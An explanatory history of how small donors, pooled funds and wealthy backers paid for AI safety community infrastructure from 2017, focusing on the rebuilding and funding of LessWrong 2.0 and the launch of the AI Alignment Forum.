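# Small-donor funding of AI safety's forums and training camps: LessWrong 2.0, the AI Alignment Forum and AI Safety Camp

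## Who paid for AI safety in 2017, and what was missing

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, above all the risk that very capable systems will act against the interests of the people who build and use them. Much of its early discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts. Starting in 2017, a handful of people rebuilt the declining forum, opened the AI Alignment Forum for researchers, and began to run AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research in small teams. Forums, camps, courses and venues like these are a field's community infrastructure, meaning the shared services that help people talk, learn and meet, rather than the research itself.

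AI safety was a small field in 2017. The oldest group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a few others that had started by then, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute in Boston and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI, then a two-year-old nonprofit, also did some safety work. Large-scale funding had only recently begun. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

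In 2017 AI safety had little in the way of the journals, regular conferences and degree courses through which students in older disciplines find out which problems are open and who is working on them. Someone in a city without one of the institutes had few people to ask and no obvious first step, however much money the institutes had. Many of AI safety's donors came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, judged in its *CEA update, December 2017* that the movement was by then shorter of talent than of money.

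### The large foundation

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the only AI safety funder on the scale of a large foundation. Its staff investigate and recommend grants. Much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Good Ventures decides whether to accept the recommendations.

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2017 was $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Under the same agreement, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. The foundation wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was general AI research, so the grant's size is a poor guide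 to how much the foundation would pay for safety research alone.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017 it recommended another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall, but its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* says the main reason for the grant was a very positive review of one line of MIRI's work by a single outside machine learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly. Earlier that year, the Future of Humanity Institute had received $1,995,425, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

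The foundation also funded shared services. In July 2017 it recommended $403,890 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new charity that gives university research groups the practical help their universities are slow to provide. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* mentions web development and running events. CEA got $2.5 million, partly for conferences and local groups. These recipients could all use six or seven figures at a time, unlike a pair of programmers with a forum to rebuild or volunteers who wanted to rent a house for a fortnight.

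### Why a small request is expensive

Before a foundation makes a grant, it has to learn who the applicants are, whether their plan makes sense and whether someone else would fund it anyway. It then has to write up the grant, approve it, do the legal checks and send the money. Most of these steps are needed whether the request is for $20,000 or $2 million. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, wrote that needing approval from Karnofsky and Tuna could be prohibitive for very small or urgent grants.

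An Open Philanthropy employee's rough guess, which CEA published after its own first round of small grants, was that each of the foundation's grants took between 13 and 75 hours of staff time. If a $20,000 request takes the minimum and a $2 million request the maximum, the foundation grants about $1,500 per hour of staff time on the small request and about $27,000 per hour on the large one. A commenter who had made grants at Open Philanthropy confirmed the range and added that hours rise with the size of the grant, though less than proportionally. A grant a hundredth the size therefore takes far more than a hundredth of the work to assess, though the usual complaint that it takes nearly as much is slightly exaggerated.

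Individual donors could not easily fill the gap, since few of them had the time or knowledge to vet a stranger's project. CEA set up EA Grants for this reason. *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants*, from June 2017, said that few donors were funding small projects run by individuals, and offered individuals up to £100,000 each from a pot of £500,000.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) received more applications than it had planned for. According to its *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, 722 people applied, and three staff members rejected 413 of them at the first reading. They scored the rest on track record, values and plans, and interviewed 63, most of them in three ten-minute conversations. CEA gave a total of £369,924 to 22 applicants, including the new LessWrong, and kept the rest of the fund for possible renewals. It referred another 11 applicants to Open Philanthropy.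 About a third of the money granted went to work on the long-term future, a category that included AI safety, and nearly all the rest went to projects for the effective altruism community.

The programme took staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) about 740 hours, with another 100 expected. CEA calculated that it had given away £600 per hour of staff time, against an estimated £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. The second figure was based on a hypothetical case in which Open Philanthropy gave the whole £500,000 to one recipient after 25 hours of work, so the comparison is less unfavourable to CEA than it looks. CEA valued the programme's 840 hours at about £47,000, a little under a tenth of the £500,000. Before the projects had produced results, CEA guessed that about a quarter of them would not have existed without the programme, and that the others got more of their founders' time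 because of it.

Ten-minute interviews were fast, but they favour people who are already well known. CEA reported that many of the best applicants were already so involved in the community that its assessors had frequent conflicts of interest. It hid the names on written applications and excluded one assessor, who had also applied, from discussions of his own case. Open Philanthropy had the same problem on a larger scale. It disclosed that when it made the OpenAI grant, two OpenAI researchers were advising it and sharing a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them.

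### Three kinds of money outside a foundation

A project that says it had no funding from a large foundation may have relied on many small gifts, a pooled fund, or one wealthy person. The source of its money determines how many people it has to convince and what happens to it when one of them loses interest.

Small donors are people who give at most some tens of thousands of dollars of their own money. MIRI had enough of them to run a public fundraiser every year, and in December 2017 its fundraiser passed the last of three targets (MIRI, 2017). But the term "individual donors" is loose even here, because a fundraiser's total can combine a few very large gifts with hundreds of modest ones. Cryptocurrency prices soared that year and made some of MIRI's supporters rich.

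A pooled fund collects gifts from many donors and lets a few managers choose the grants. CEA opened four such funds, called EA Funds, in February 2017. One was for the long-run future and soon became known as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which lasted until the announcement of its closure in August 2026. A donor divided a gift among the four funds on the website and paid CEA, which issued a single tax receipt. The money then belonged to CEA, and the donor had no further say in it. CEA set it aside until the fund's manager recommended a grant and CEA's trustees approved it, then paid the recipient.

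Vaughan justified the arrangement as a division of labour. A careful donor has to decide which problem matters most, which approaches to it work, which charities carry them out well, and which of those charities will still be short of money after everyone else has given. The first question depends largely on the donor's values. The other three, especially the last, require up-to-date knowledge of what other funders intend, which a professional grantmaker has and a software engineer with $2,000 to give does not.

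All the first managers of the EA Funds worked at Open Philanthropy or at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) presented this as an advantage. Critics objected that if a manager paid for something Open Philanthropy would have supported anyway, the foundation could give less, and the small donors would in effect have given their money to Good Ventures. One commenter called the scheme basically equivalent to giving to GiveWell or Open Philanthropy with a restriction on the cause. Vaughan conceded that the fund could end up replacing the foundation's money but argued that even this worst case was good, because the foundation's last dollar was probably well spent. He also listed grants that a manager could make from the fund but not from the foundation: very small ones, urgent ones, ones that might embarrass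 a big institution, and ones to groups that already got the largest share of their budget that Open Philanthropy would cover.

The ties were close. Nick Beckstead, who managed the long-run fund, was also an Open Philanthropy program officer and investigated its 2017 grants to both MIRI and CEA. He was a trustee of CEA, and he ran an older pool, the EA Giving Group, which had grown out of advice to a large private donor.

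The fund's first grant went to BERI in March 2017. BERI's founder, the mathematician Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000, and Beckstead gave all $14,838 that the fund held. The remaining $35,000 or so came from the EA Giving Group and from a personal donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor may recommend gifts. His reasons, given in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), were that the idea made sense, that he knew Critch and believed he could do it, and that it would be easy to check on progress in a year or two. Beckstead did not look hard for other funders, since he thought he was the natural first person to ask. He was giving away other people's money, and the large foundation that employed him would have struggled to make the decision so lightly.

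The LTFF grew slowly. A committee took over from Beckstead in 2018, and the fund gave away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Bergal, who later chaired the fund, counts it among the first funders to make small grants to individuals. EA Funds stated in 2023 that most of the LTFF's money over the years had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, although the foundation had recently supplied a substantial part. That statement does not separate small donations from six-figure ones.

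Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the most important wealthy donor in this history. He gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The programme had begun that September with grants of $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. BERI therefore provided services to university groups, which Open Philanthropy helped to pay for, and also distributed Tallinn's money through grants that Critch had a large part in choosing.

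In 2019 BERI gave up the second role, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over much of it. SFF traces its first $2 million or so to Tallinn, by way of BERI. Its 2019 round was open to charities but not individuals, according to *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, so a project without legal status needed an established charity to receive the money for it. A changing panel of assessors studies the applications and makes recommendations, so several people share the judgement, but the money comes from very few donors. For years it came mainly from Tallinn. He and Moskovitz are both listed as sources of funds for SFF's main 2026 round, which came to $63.64 million.

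### Where the EA Grants money came from

EA Grants does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. A reader of the June 2017 announcement asked whether CEA had raised the £500,000 and was told that a "large donor" had given all of it for this purpose. CEA did not name the donor.

Two months later CEA and Open Philanthropy published the details of the foundation's $2.5 million grant to CEA, which dated from March. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* lists EA Grants among the activities the money would "partially fund". CEA expected to pass on about half of the grant, through EA Grants or to local groups (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017). That half, about $1.25 million, could have covered the whole EA Grants pot of about $650,000. After the first round CEA also said that Open Philanthropy had found the project compelling enough to fund.

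The unnamed donor, then, was probably Open Philanthropy, though the word "partially" leaves room for someone else. Even full accounts might not show how much difference the foundation made, because private donors can respond to a foundation's grant by giving to other causes instead. CEA expected some of its larger individual supporters to give less once they heard about the $2.5 million, and estimated that it would end up only $1.5 million better off.

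CEA changed who made the decision. Someone who received £10,000 from EA Grants had convinced a few CEA employees in half an hour of interviews, but the money quite possibly still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

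## LessWrong 2.0: reviving a forum on $90,000

Oliver Habryka had just left a job at CEA when he applied to its new EA Grants programme for money to rebuild LessWrong. He received about £60,000 ($80,000), roughly a sixth of what CEA gave away in the programme's first round. By then LessWrong had been losing writers for years, and several earlier attempts to revive it had failed.

### How the old site declined

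LessWrong began as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote so much there that he set up his own site, which opened to other people's posts in March 2009. He arranged his essays on reasoning, science and AI into the Sequences, a long series meant to be read in order, which became the forum's common background. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the new project's first announcement, the great majority of the old site's top contributors had spent at least three months reading the Sequences and similar material before doing anything else there.

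Yudkowsky then turned to fiction, publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* chapter by chapter from 2010 to 2015. It brought many new readers to the forum but took up much of his time. He also fell out with some of the moderators and readers, and gradually stopped running the forum. In 2013 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most popular contributors, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and put most of his writing there. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak, according to the history of the site on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

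A few users made things worse by abusing the voting system. LessWrong readers could vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to each author's score, called karma. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first public discussion of mass downvoting to June 2014. Moderators banned one user for it in July, and he had apparently returned under another name by December. Habryka later recalled that one man was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked, and that moderators spent hours a day trying to undo the damage. The forum ran on an old copy of Reddit's code that had almost no tools for dealing with this. In December 2016 the moderators switched off downvoting for everyone, which stopped the attacks but left readers unable to vote down bad posts.

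### Three explanations

By the time Habryka became interested in the old site, its users had more or less agreed to make Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, their "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software for the person with the last word on a project. Habryka asked Graves on a New Year's Eve walk whether he could revive LessWrong. Graves had no plans of his own for it and said yes.

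In September 2017 Habryka posted his plans on the old site. He quoted three people's explanations of what was wrong and answered each one.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning, thought the community had lost its single shared conversation. She believed that humanity was in grave danger and needed exceptionally good thinking to survive. She also thought rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of contributing some of it, though she conceded that this sounded like hubris. To do it, they would have to build on each other's work. That is much easier when everyone has read the same central posts and uses the same terms, and when a writer whose mistake has come to light has to fix or defend it. LessWrong had once worked this way. People were still writing good things in 2016, but on so many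 blogs and Facebook pages that a writer could not rely on the right people reading an argument, or on anyone objecting if he later ignored the evidence against it.

Most of this would be true of any group that works on hard problems. The premises about humanity's fate explain why a charity concerned with the long-term future would pay for a web forum. The difficulty with Salamon's argument is that a common site benefits the community, but a writer with a popular blog gives up control, and perhaps readers, by moving there.

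Habryka agreed with her and saw the loss of common knowledge as the biggest problem for the new site to solve. He wrote that an excellent Facebook discussion has no title, is hard to link to, and is forgotten within a week. He compared the community to a physics profession with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old.

A commenter called Alexandros made the more practical complaint that nobody was in charge. Yudkowsky had shaped the forum and left without handing it over, and it was unclear whether he could still veto changes. The page banner carried three logos, and readers could not tell which was the owner's. Alexandros thought having a contractor do some development part-time was barely better than having no developers, since an obvious vacancy would at least encourage someone to fill it. He wanted one committed leader with a simple plan and the backing of the community's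 best-known writers. He also expected any community blog to fail because strong writers like their independence, so he proposed a page of ranked links to other people's sites instead.

Habryka was most confident that he had solved the lack of anyone with the authority, money and motivation to fix things, which he thought had caused most of the other problems. He argued that online forums decline by default, so it makes more sense to ask why LessWrong should have succeeded than why it failed. He himself had put off work for months, vaguely hoping that Arbital, a new website for collaborative explanations, would take care of it. Now he had Graves's approval, the agreement of the people with a stake in the site, and some funding.

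He also promised many of the core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy and running for five years. Authors had told him in interviews that they did not want to write for a site they expected to decline, and their reluctance made the decline more likely. The promise was an attempt to break that cycle. It was bold, since he had far less than five years of funding.

Scott Alexander was the most pessimistic of the three. He gave eight reasons why LessWrong had declined, and five of them had nothing to do with software:

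- Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them, readers found a random collection of topics, most of which did not interest them.
- He could be original without sounding like a crank. Other writers tended to be either dull or cranky, so someone was always complaining.
- The subjects themselves attract cranks.
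- Communities drift into parodies of themselves, and serious writers did not want to appear next to the sillier posts.
- The audience mixed accomplished engineers with clever, lonely teenagers, who had little in common.
- The rule against discussing politics was vague, and nobody enforced it well. One political extremist had also learned to use karma as a weapon.
- The site had a "Main" section for important posts and a "Discussion" section for casual ones. People became afraid to post in Main, so nearly everything ended up in Discussion.
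- The best writers left for blogs, Tumblr and Facebook. Newcomers remained, which gave everyone else another reason to stay away.

Alexander feared that the people trying to revive the site were addressing only the last of these reasons and part of the second-to-last, and that the others would make the revival fail anyway.

Habryka replied that he had spent about as much effort on quality and tone as on politics and site structure. He thought the embarrassing posts were a normal result of having new members. First-year physics students also have naive ideas about how to do physics, and they improve by stating them and hearing why they are wrong. The top commenters he had interviewed had usually needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight before they posted often. A forum therefore has to let beginners write without making everyone read their posts and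 comments. In response to the point about Yudkowsky's special talent, Habryka named half a dozen other people, including Alexander, who could write sensibly on the same subjects.

This answers the complaints about cranks and teenagers well, but it is a weaker answer to Alexander's opening point. A filter can pick out the best posts on decision theory and self-help, but it can't make them feel like parts of the same project. The new site did get some help from LessWrong's old author, Yudkowsky, who began publishing a new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, there in October 2017, about five weeks after the site opened to the public.

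Habryka's plan drew almost 300 comments, and some raised problems that none of the three had mentioned. One reader wanted the team to interview people it hoped to attract from outside, such as psychologists, national security officials and synthetic biologists, and to drop the in-jokes and the Harry Potter novel from the front page. Habryka answered that online communities more often fail by being boring than by being weird, and that the most popular ones have strong cultures of their own. The reader then said that "rationality community" can mean either a group of people trying to reason better or a circle of friends with similar hobbies and tastes in fiction, and that someone could be a great asset to the first without wanting to join the second. The objection matters because the site's supporters justified it by its importance to the world, and the people most able to act on its ideas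 might never feel at home there.

### Who worked on it, and for how much

The initial budget was $90,000. EA Grants supplied $80,000, and Eric Rogstad personally gave the other $10,000 and helped Habryka set up the new site's architecture. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the site full-time. Raymond Arnold did part-time web development, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the karma system. MIRI contributed some of Graves's working hours, which do not appear in the budget.

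A commenter on the results of the first EA Grants round wrote that £60,000 sounded like a really large amount and struggled to imagine what it would pay for. Another replied that the work could easily take one or two person-years. A third, evidently from the team, estimated that the Reddit code beneath the old site had taken at least ten person-years. The new team had put in about one person-year so far and had built less than half of the features it planned.

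Habryka has said that a software engineer in the United States could make between $150,000 and $250,000 soon after graduating. The project's entire budget, including two full-time people and servers, was less than one such salary. The Centre for Effective Altruism found that most applicants in its first round also asked for a living wage, at or below what nonprofits normally pay. The founders gave up much more in pay than Rogstad gave in cash, which in effect made them among the project's larger donors.

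Habryka had worked at CEA, so it had reasons to trust him beyond his written application. Finalists whom the assessors already knew well had one interview instead of the usual three.

### What fiscal sponsorship allowed

LessWrong 2.0 was legally a project of CFAR, which acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives gifts on behalf of a project and handles its accounts. American donors could deduct gifts to CFAR for LessWrong from their taxable income. Habryka did not have to found a charity first, and CFAR's staff did much of the bookkeeping.

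Sponsorship also avoided a tax problem. CEA confirmed that anyone who took an EA Grant directly had to treat it as personal income. A programmer who accepted $80,000 directly and used it to pay colleagues and server bills would have had to sort out with the tax authorities how much of it was his. CEA paid some grants to institutions instead, and when several people were to share a grant, it usually let an institution help divide the money.

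The arrangement became more valuable as the sums grew, because some later funders would only pay charities. But it makes the money harder to trace, because a general gift to CFAR could pay for workshops, LessWrong or both, and the public record does not show which.

### What the team built

Most of the early work went into replacing the code. Almost every volunteer who had tried to improve the old site had given up. Habryka wrote that adding link posts, which point to an article elsewhere, would have taken about three weeks of getting permissions and working with contractors on the old system, but took an afternoon on the new one. The practical side of his answer to Alexandros was that a leader can do little with a site he cannot change. Habryka admits he was not a very good programmer at the time, and some of his early code slowed the site down for years. He also came to think visible effort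 had mattered almost as much as the features, because people he interviewed could see that somebody was looking after the site, much as they can with a clean house.

Salamon's argument led to the features for preserving good writing. The front page prominently displayed a small canon, which included the Sequences and a collection of Alexander's best essays. Users could arrange their own or other people's posts into new sequences, which others could vote and comment on. The site tracked how much of each sequence a reader had finished. Habryka wanted a canon whose texts could be revised or replaced if someone criticized them strongly enough, as happens with textbooks.

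To deal with the problem of beginners and cranks, the team changed where a post appears. Under the plan, a new post would show up only on its author's blog-like personal page and on the front pages of that author's followers. A moderator or a user with enough karma could then promote it to the main front page. An algorithm would rank posts there by votes and age, whereas the old Discussion section had put the newest first. Moderators would also pick about three posts a week to email to subscribers. No one would have to decide anymore whether a post was important enough for the old Main section.

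Personal blogs were also meant to win back writers who valued their independence. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* describes a tool that automatically copied new posts from an author's own blog, and a plan to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts. Alexander could stay on Slate Star Codex and still take part in the shared conversation. The arrangement was a compromise between Salamon, who wanted everybody in one place, and Alexandros, who thought strong writers would never agree to that.

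### Weighted votes

The team also replaced the old site's equal votes with weighted ones. A vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 25 points cast a vote worth 2 and a user with 3,125 points cast a vote worth 5. Each extra unit of weight took five times as much karma, which gave veterans more influence but kept them from easily outvoting everyone else.

Weighting votes by karma would not have been enough to stop the man with the fake accounts. The formula gives an account with one point of karma a weight of zero, but a forum that wants new members has to give them some say. If each new account had a vote worth 1, a hundred fake ones would still outweigh nineteen users with 3,125 points each. The team therefore also built tools that let moderators see who had voted on a post and from which internet address, and cancel all of a user's past and future votes.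 They also planned a group of trusted users, the Sunshine Regiment, with limited powers such as pausing a heated thread.

Habryka was also experimenting with a more ambitious scheme, "eigenkarma", based on the method that Google used to rank web pages. Under eigenkarma a user's standing depends on upvotes from other users, and each upvote counts in proportion to the standing of the person who gave it:

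standing of user *i* = sum over all users *j* of (share of *j*'s upvotes that go to *i*) × (standing of *j*)

The definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve all the equations at once. A fake account passes on hardly any standing if no respected user has upvoted it. The system is more vulnerable to a ring of fake accounts that upvote one another. One commenter advised the team to start the calculation from a few accounts it already trusted, even if this seemed unfair, because anyone willing to create thousands of accounts can easily exploit a system that treats them all alike.

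Other readers objected that both kinds of karma reward people for writing a lot, so someone who posts a thousand passable comments can overtake someone who posts ten excellent ones. One of them suggested dividing a user's net votes by the number of times people had read that user's work, then multiplying by the number of posts raised to the power of 0.3. Under that formula, a person with a thousand posts would have about eight times the karma of an equally well-liked person with one. Another reader defended the reward for quantity because it makes a banned user work harder to regain influence with a new account.

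### The move and the recovery

The new site opened to the public on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com. Habryka promised that people who had at least 1,000 karma on the old site a week earlier could vote on whether the new site should take over the original address. A vote against would probably have meant archiving LessWrong rather than keeping the old site running. The vote took place in March 2018, and by 23 March the new site was at lesswrong.com.

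Activity then recovered and held steady, according to the EA Forum. Comparisons with 2017 make the new site look better than comparisons with the early 2010s would, because by 2017 the old site was close to its lowest point, with few of its best writers left and downvoting switched off. The effect of the software is also hard to separate from other changes. Yudkowsky's return as an author helped at the start, and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 almost any established forum about AI could expect more readers.

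The number of posts or visits also can't show whether Habryka achieved what he set out to do. He wanted people to build on each other's ideas, and a forum where everyone repeats the same arguments could have just as many posts and visits. Surveys of readers and researchers are better evidence of influence, though they have problems too.

### Who paid from 2018 to 2021

In February or March 2018, BERI gave CFAR $100,000 to develop LessWrong 2.0, as Rice records in *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The money was probably part of Tallinn's gift to BERI the previous December. The grant more than doubled what the project had raised.

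Grants naming LessWrong are then hard to find until April 2020. The $190,000 from CEA, Rogstad and BERI would have had to last almost three years, at less than $70,000 a year. The team began with two full-time staff and also opened the AI Alignment Forum in that time, so it seems unlikely that they managed on this alone. Either private donors gave without publicity, or CFAR paid some of the bills from its general funds.

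CFAR, LessWrong's legal parent, had money it could have spent on the forum. Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million for CFAR's general support in 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) includes an unrestricted donation of $150,000 to CFAR. In the last quarter of that year, Tallinn and SFF gave it another $200,000 between them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), which has no separate entry for LessWrong. CFAR had its own staff and workshops to pay for, and it is unknown how much of this money, if any, reached the forum. LessWrong did benefit from Open Philanthropy before 2020, at least indirectly, because the foundation had helped to finance EA Grants and was helping to keep CFAR in business.

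Open Philanthropy made its first grant to LessWrong by name in April 2020, giving $300,000 in general support (Good Ventures, *LessWrong — General Support*). According to Open Philanthropy, the grant also covered the team's work on other websites and projects for rationalists and effective altruists. Open Philanthropy gave a further $460,000 (Good Ventures, *LessWrong — General Support (2021)*) in May 2021 on the same terms.

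LessWrong raised still more through SFF's process. In the first half of 2020, SFF recommended $430,000 for LessWrong: $290,000 from SFF's own funds, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. This was the most any applicant received in that round, and nearly a quarter of the $1.82 million listed in SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). A year later Tallinn alone gave $1,055,000, according to SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). CFAR received the money on LessWrong's behalf both times.

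| Year | Source | Amount for LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CEA, through EA Grants | $80,000 |
| 2017 | Eric Rogstad | $10,000 |
| 2018 | BERI | $100,000 |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 |
| 2020 | SFF's own funds | $290,000 |
| 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF's process | $110,000 |
| 2020 | Jed McCaleb, through SFF's process | $30,000 |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $460,000 |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF's process | $1,055,000 |
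| | **Total** | **$2,435,000** |

The table leaves out general gifts to CFAR and anything donors gave privately. It also stops in mid-2021, the year the team became Lightcone Infrastructure and took on larger projects. By July 2022, the EA Forum listed SFF's total for LessWrong and Lightcone as more than $2.3 million, about $800,000 more than the SFF grants in the table.

SFF chooses its grants through the S-Process. Each of about six recommenders estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. Each funder makes a similar estimate of how much money to entrust to each recommender. Software combines the two sets of estimates into suggested grants, which the funders can adjust. SFF designed the system to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are lukewarm.

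Habryka was a recommender in both of the rounds that funded LessWrong. SFF's announcements listed him as a recommender but did not state whether he stayed out of decisions about his own project. In most rounds any recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant, but in the first half of 2020 the recommenders voted unanimously to give up that power. None of this shows that LessWrong got money it did not deserve. Tallinn and McCaleb were spending their own money and were free to disregard Habryka's opinions. Still, an outsider with an equally good forum would not have had a seat on the panel. Rogstad, the $10,000 donor from 2017, sat on two other panels, including the one in late 2020 that awarded CFAR $254,000, according to SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020).

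Rogstad's gift is the only one in the table from a small donor, at 0.4% of the total. Open Philanthropy gave 31% under its own name, or 34% counting all the EA Grants money, which it helped to provide. Tallinn gave 48% directly, or about 64% if he was also the source of the BERI and SFF grants. On those assumptions, all but $40,000 of the $2.4 million came from Tallinn or from Moskovitz and Tuna.

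## The AI Alignment Forum: a public website in place of a journal

While Habryka's team was still rebuilding LessWrong, it opened a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, for the much smaller group of researchers who work on alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. Other young fields have started a journal at this stage, but the team thought a public website would work better. Eight years later, some of the field's researchers started a journal.

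### MIRI's forum for agent foundations

MIRI had already opened a forum for technical work in late 2014. LessWrong had hosted some of the institute's mathematical discussions, but they had never been entirely on topic there. Anyone could read the new forum, but only invited people could post or comment. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI explained in *Welcome!* (2014) that several of the institute's results were still waiting for a write-up. The hard part of writing a stand-alone report was giving readers enough background to see why the result mattered, which MIRI could skip on a forum where most people already knew the background.

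MIRI launched the site publicly in March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). "Agent foundations" is theoretical work on how an ideal reasoner should behave, for instance when it has to predict its own future actions or decide whether to trust a modified version of itself. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong, according to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015). Moderators could close threads on general machine learning, existential risk, effective altruism or human rationality.

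By 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams working on machine learning systems, and the existing forum, built around MIRI's own agenda, was a poor place to discuss their work. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, Arnold (2018) described agent foundations as one of several paradigms and wanted researchers in the others to talk to each other. The old site was also awkward to maintain and hard for new researchers to get into. After several months of discussion with the people who ran it, the LessWrong team adapted its own code for a replacement, which opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October. MIRI helped the team import all the old posts (Habryka, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*), and the old site closed.

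### Two websites, one database

The Alignment Forum shares its code and database with LessWrong. At launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members, nearly all of them researchers at places like MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), or people who worked with them. Members' posts appear on both sites. Anyone can comment on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum shows only members' comments and the few outside comments that members have let in, so researchers get a quiet technical discussion there.

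An outsider starts by writing a post or comment on LessWrong, which a member can then promote to the Alignment Forum. The writer keeps control of the text and can then earn a separate Alignment Forum karma score and vote there, but doesn't automatically become a member. The separate score is meant to show what technical researchers think of someone's work, which a general LessWrong score can't. If members often promote a writer's work and vote it up, the system recommends the writer to the moderators as a possible member. The team later let non-members submit directly to the forum. The AI Alignment Forum tells new users that they will get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime.

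The team asked the people it had invited to the beta whether the site's close connection to a public forum would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The 34 replies averaged 3.7, and only one was below 3, though those who disliked the connection most may not have replied. The respondents wanted theoretical research (4.4 out of 5) about as much as machine learning research (4.2), which suited a forum meant to bring the two together.

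For the launch, the team arranged three series of introductory posts, each by people from a different research group:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program stands outside the board, but a robot can damage its own hardware.
- *Iterated Amplification*, by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, sets out a way to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. A person works with several copies of an AI system, a new system learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats with the new system.
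- *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah of CHAI, asks whether an AI system could work out what people want, and what goes wrong when it tries.

A new instalment appeared about once a day for the first weeks. The series gave newcomers a place to start and each school of researchers a readable account of what the others were doing.

### The argument for a forum

In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues said they wanted a single online hub where alignment researchers could discuss all the field's ideas. They argued that the field had to coordinate many people at many organisations with very different approaches to the problem. Two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they thought a forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and was more likely to give the field good standards and methods.

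The small size of the field helped their case. If only 50 to 100 people work on a subject, every plausible reviewer can take part in a single comment section. The AI Alignment Forum's rule of thumb was to welcome posts about anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. Journals publish very little of this, and by the time they publish a paper, its author may have spent a year on a mistake that a colleague could have spotted in an afternoon.

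One of Habryka's favourite examples is a 2018 FAQ on Christiano's research agenda by Alex Zhu, an independent researcher. Yudkowsky read it and responded in public. Habryka thinks that without the forum Zhu might have done the same work, but Yudkowsky would never have seen it and nobody else would have seen either side. A journal would be very unlikely to publish an outsider's explanation of someone else's unfinished research programme, let alone a quick reply to it.

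So the claim about speed holds up well, but the claim that forum review is more comprehensive is much weaker. The 34 people in the beta survey predicted that together they would write about one post and 3.2 comments a day. Three comments can be excellent peer review if the right people write them, but nobody on a forum is responsible for finding those people, whereas a journal editor has to find reviewers even for a careful but dull paper.

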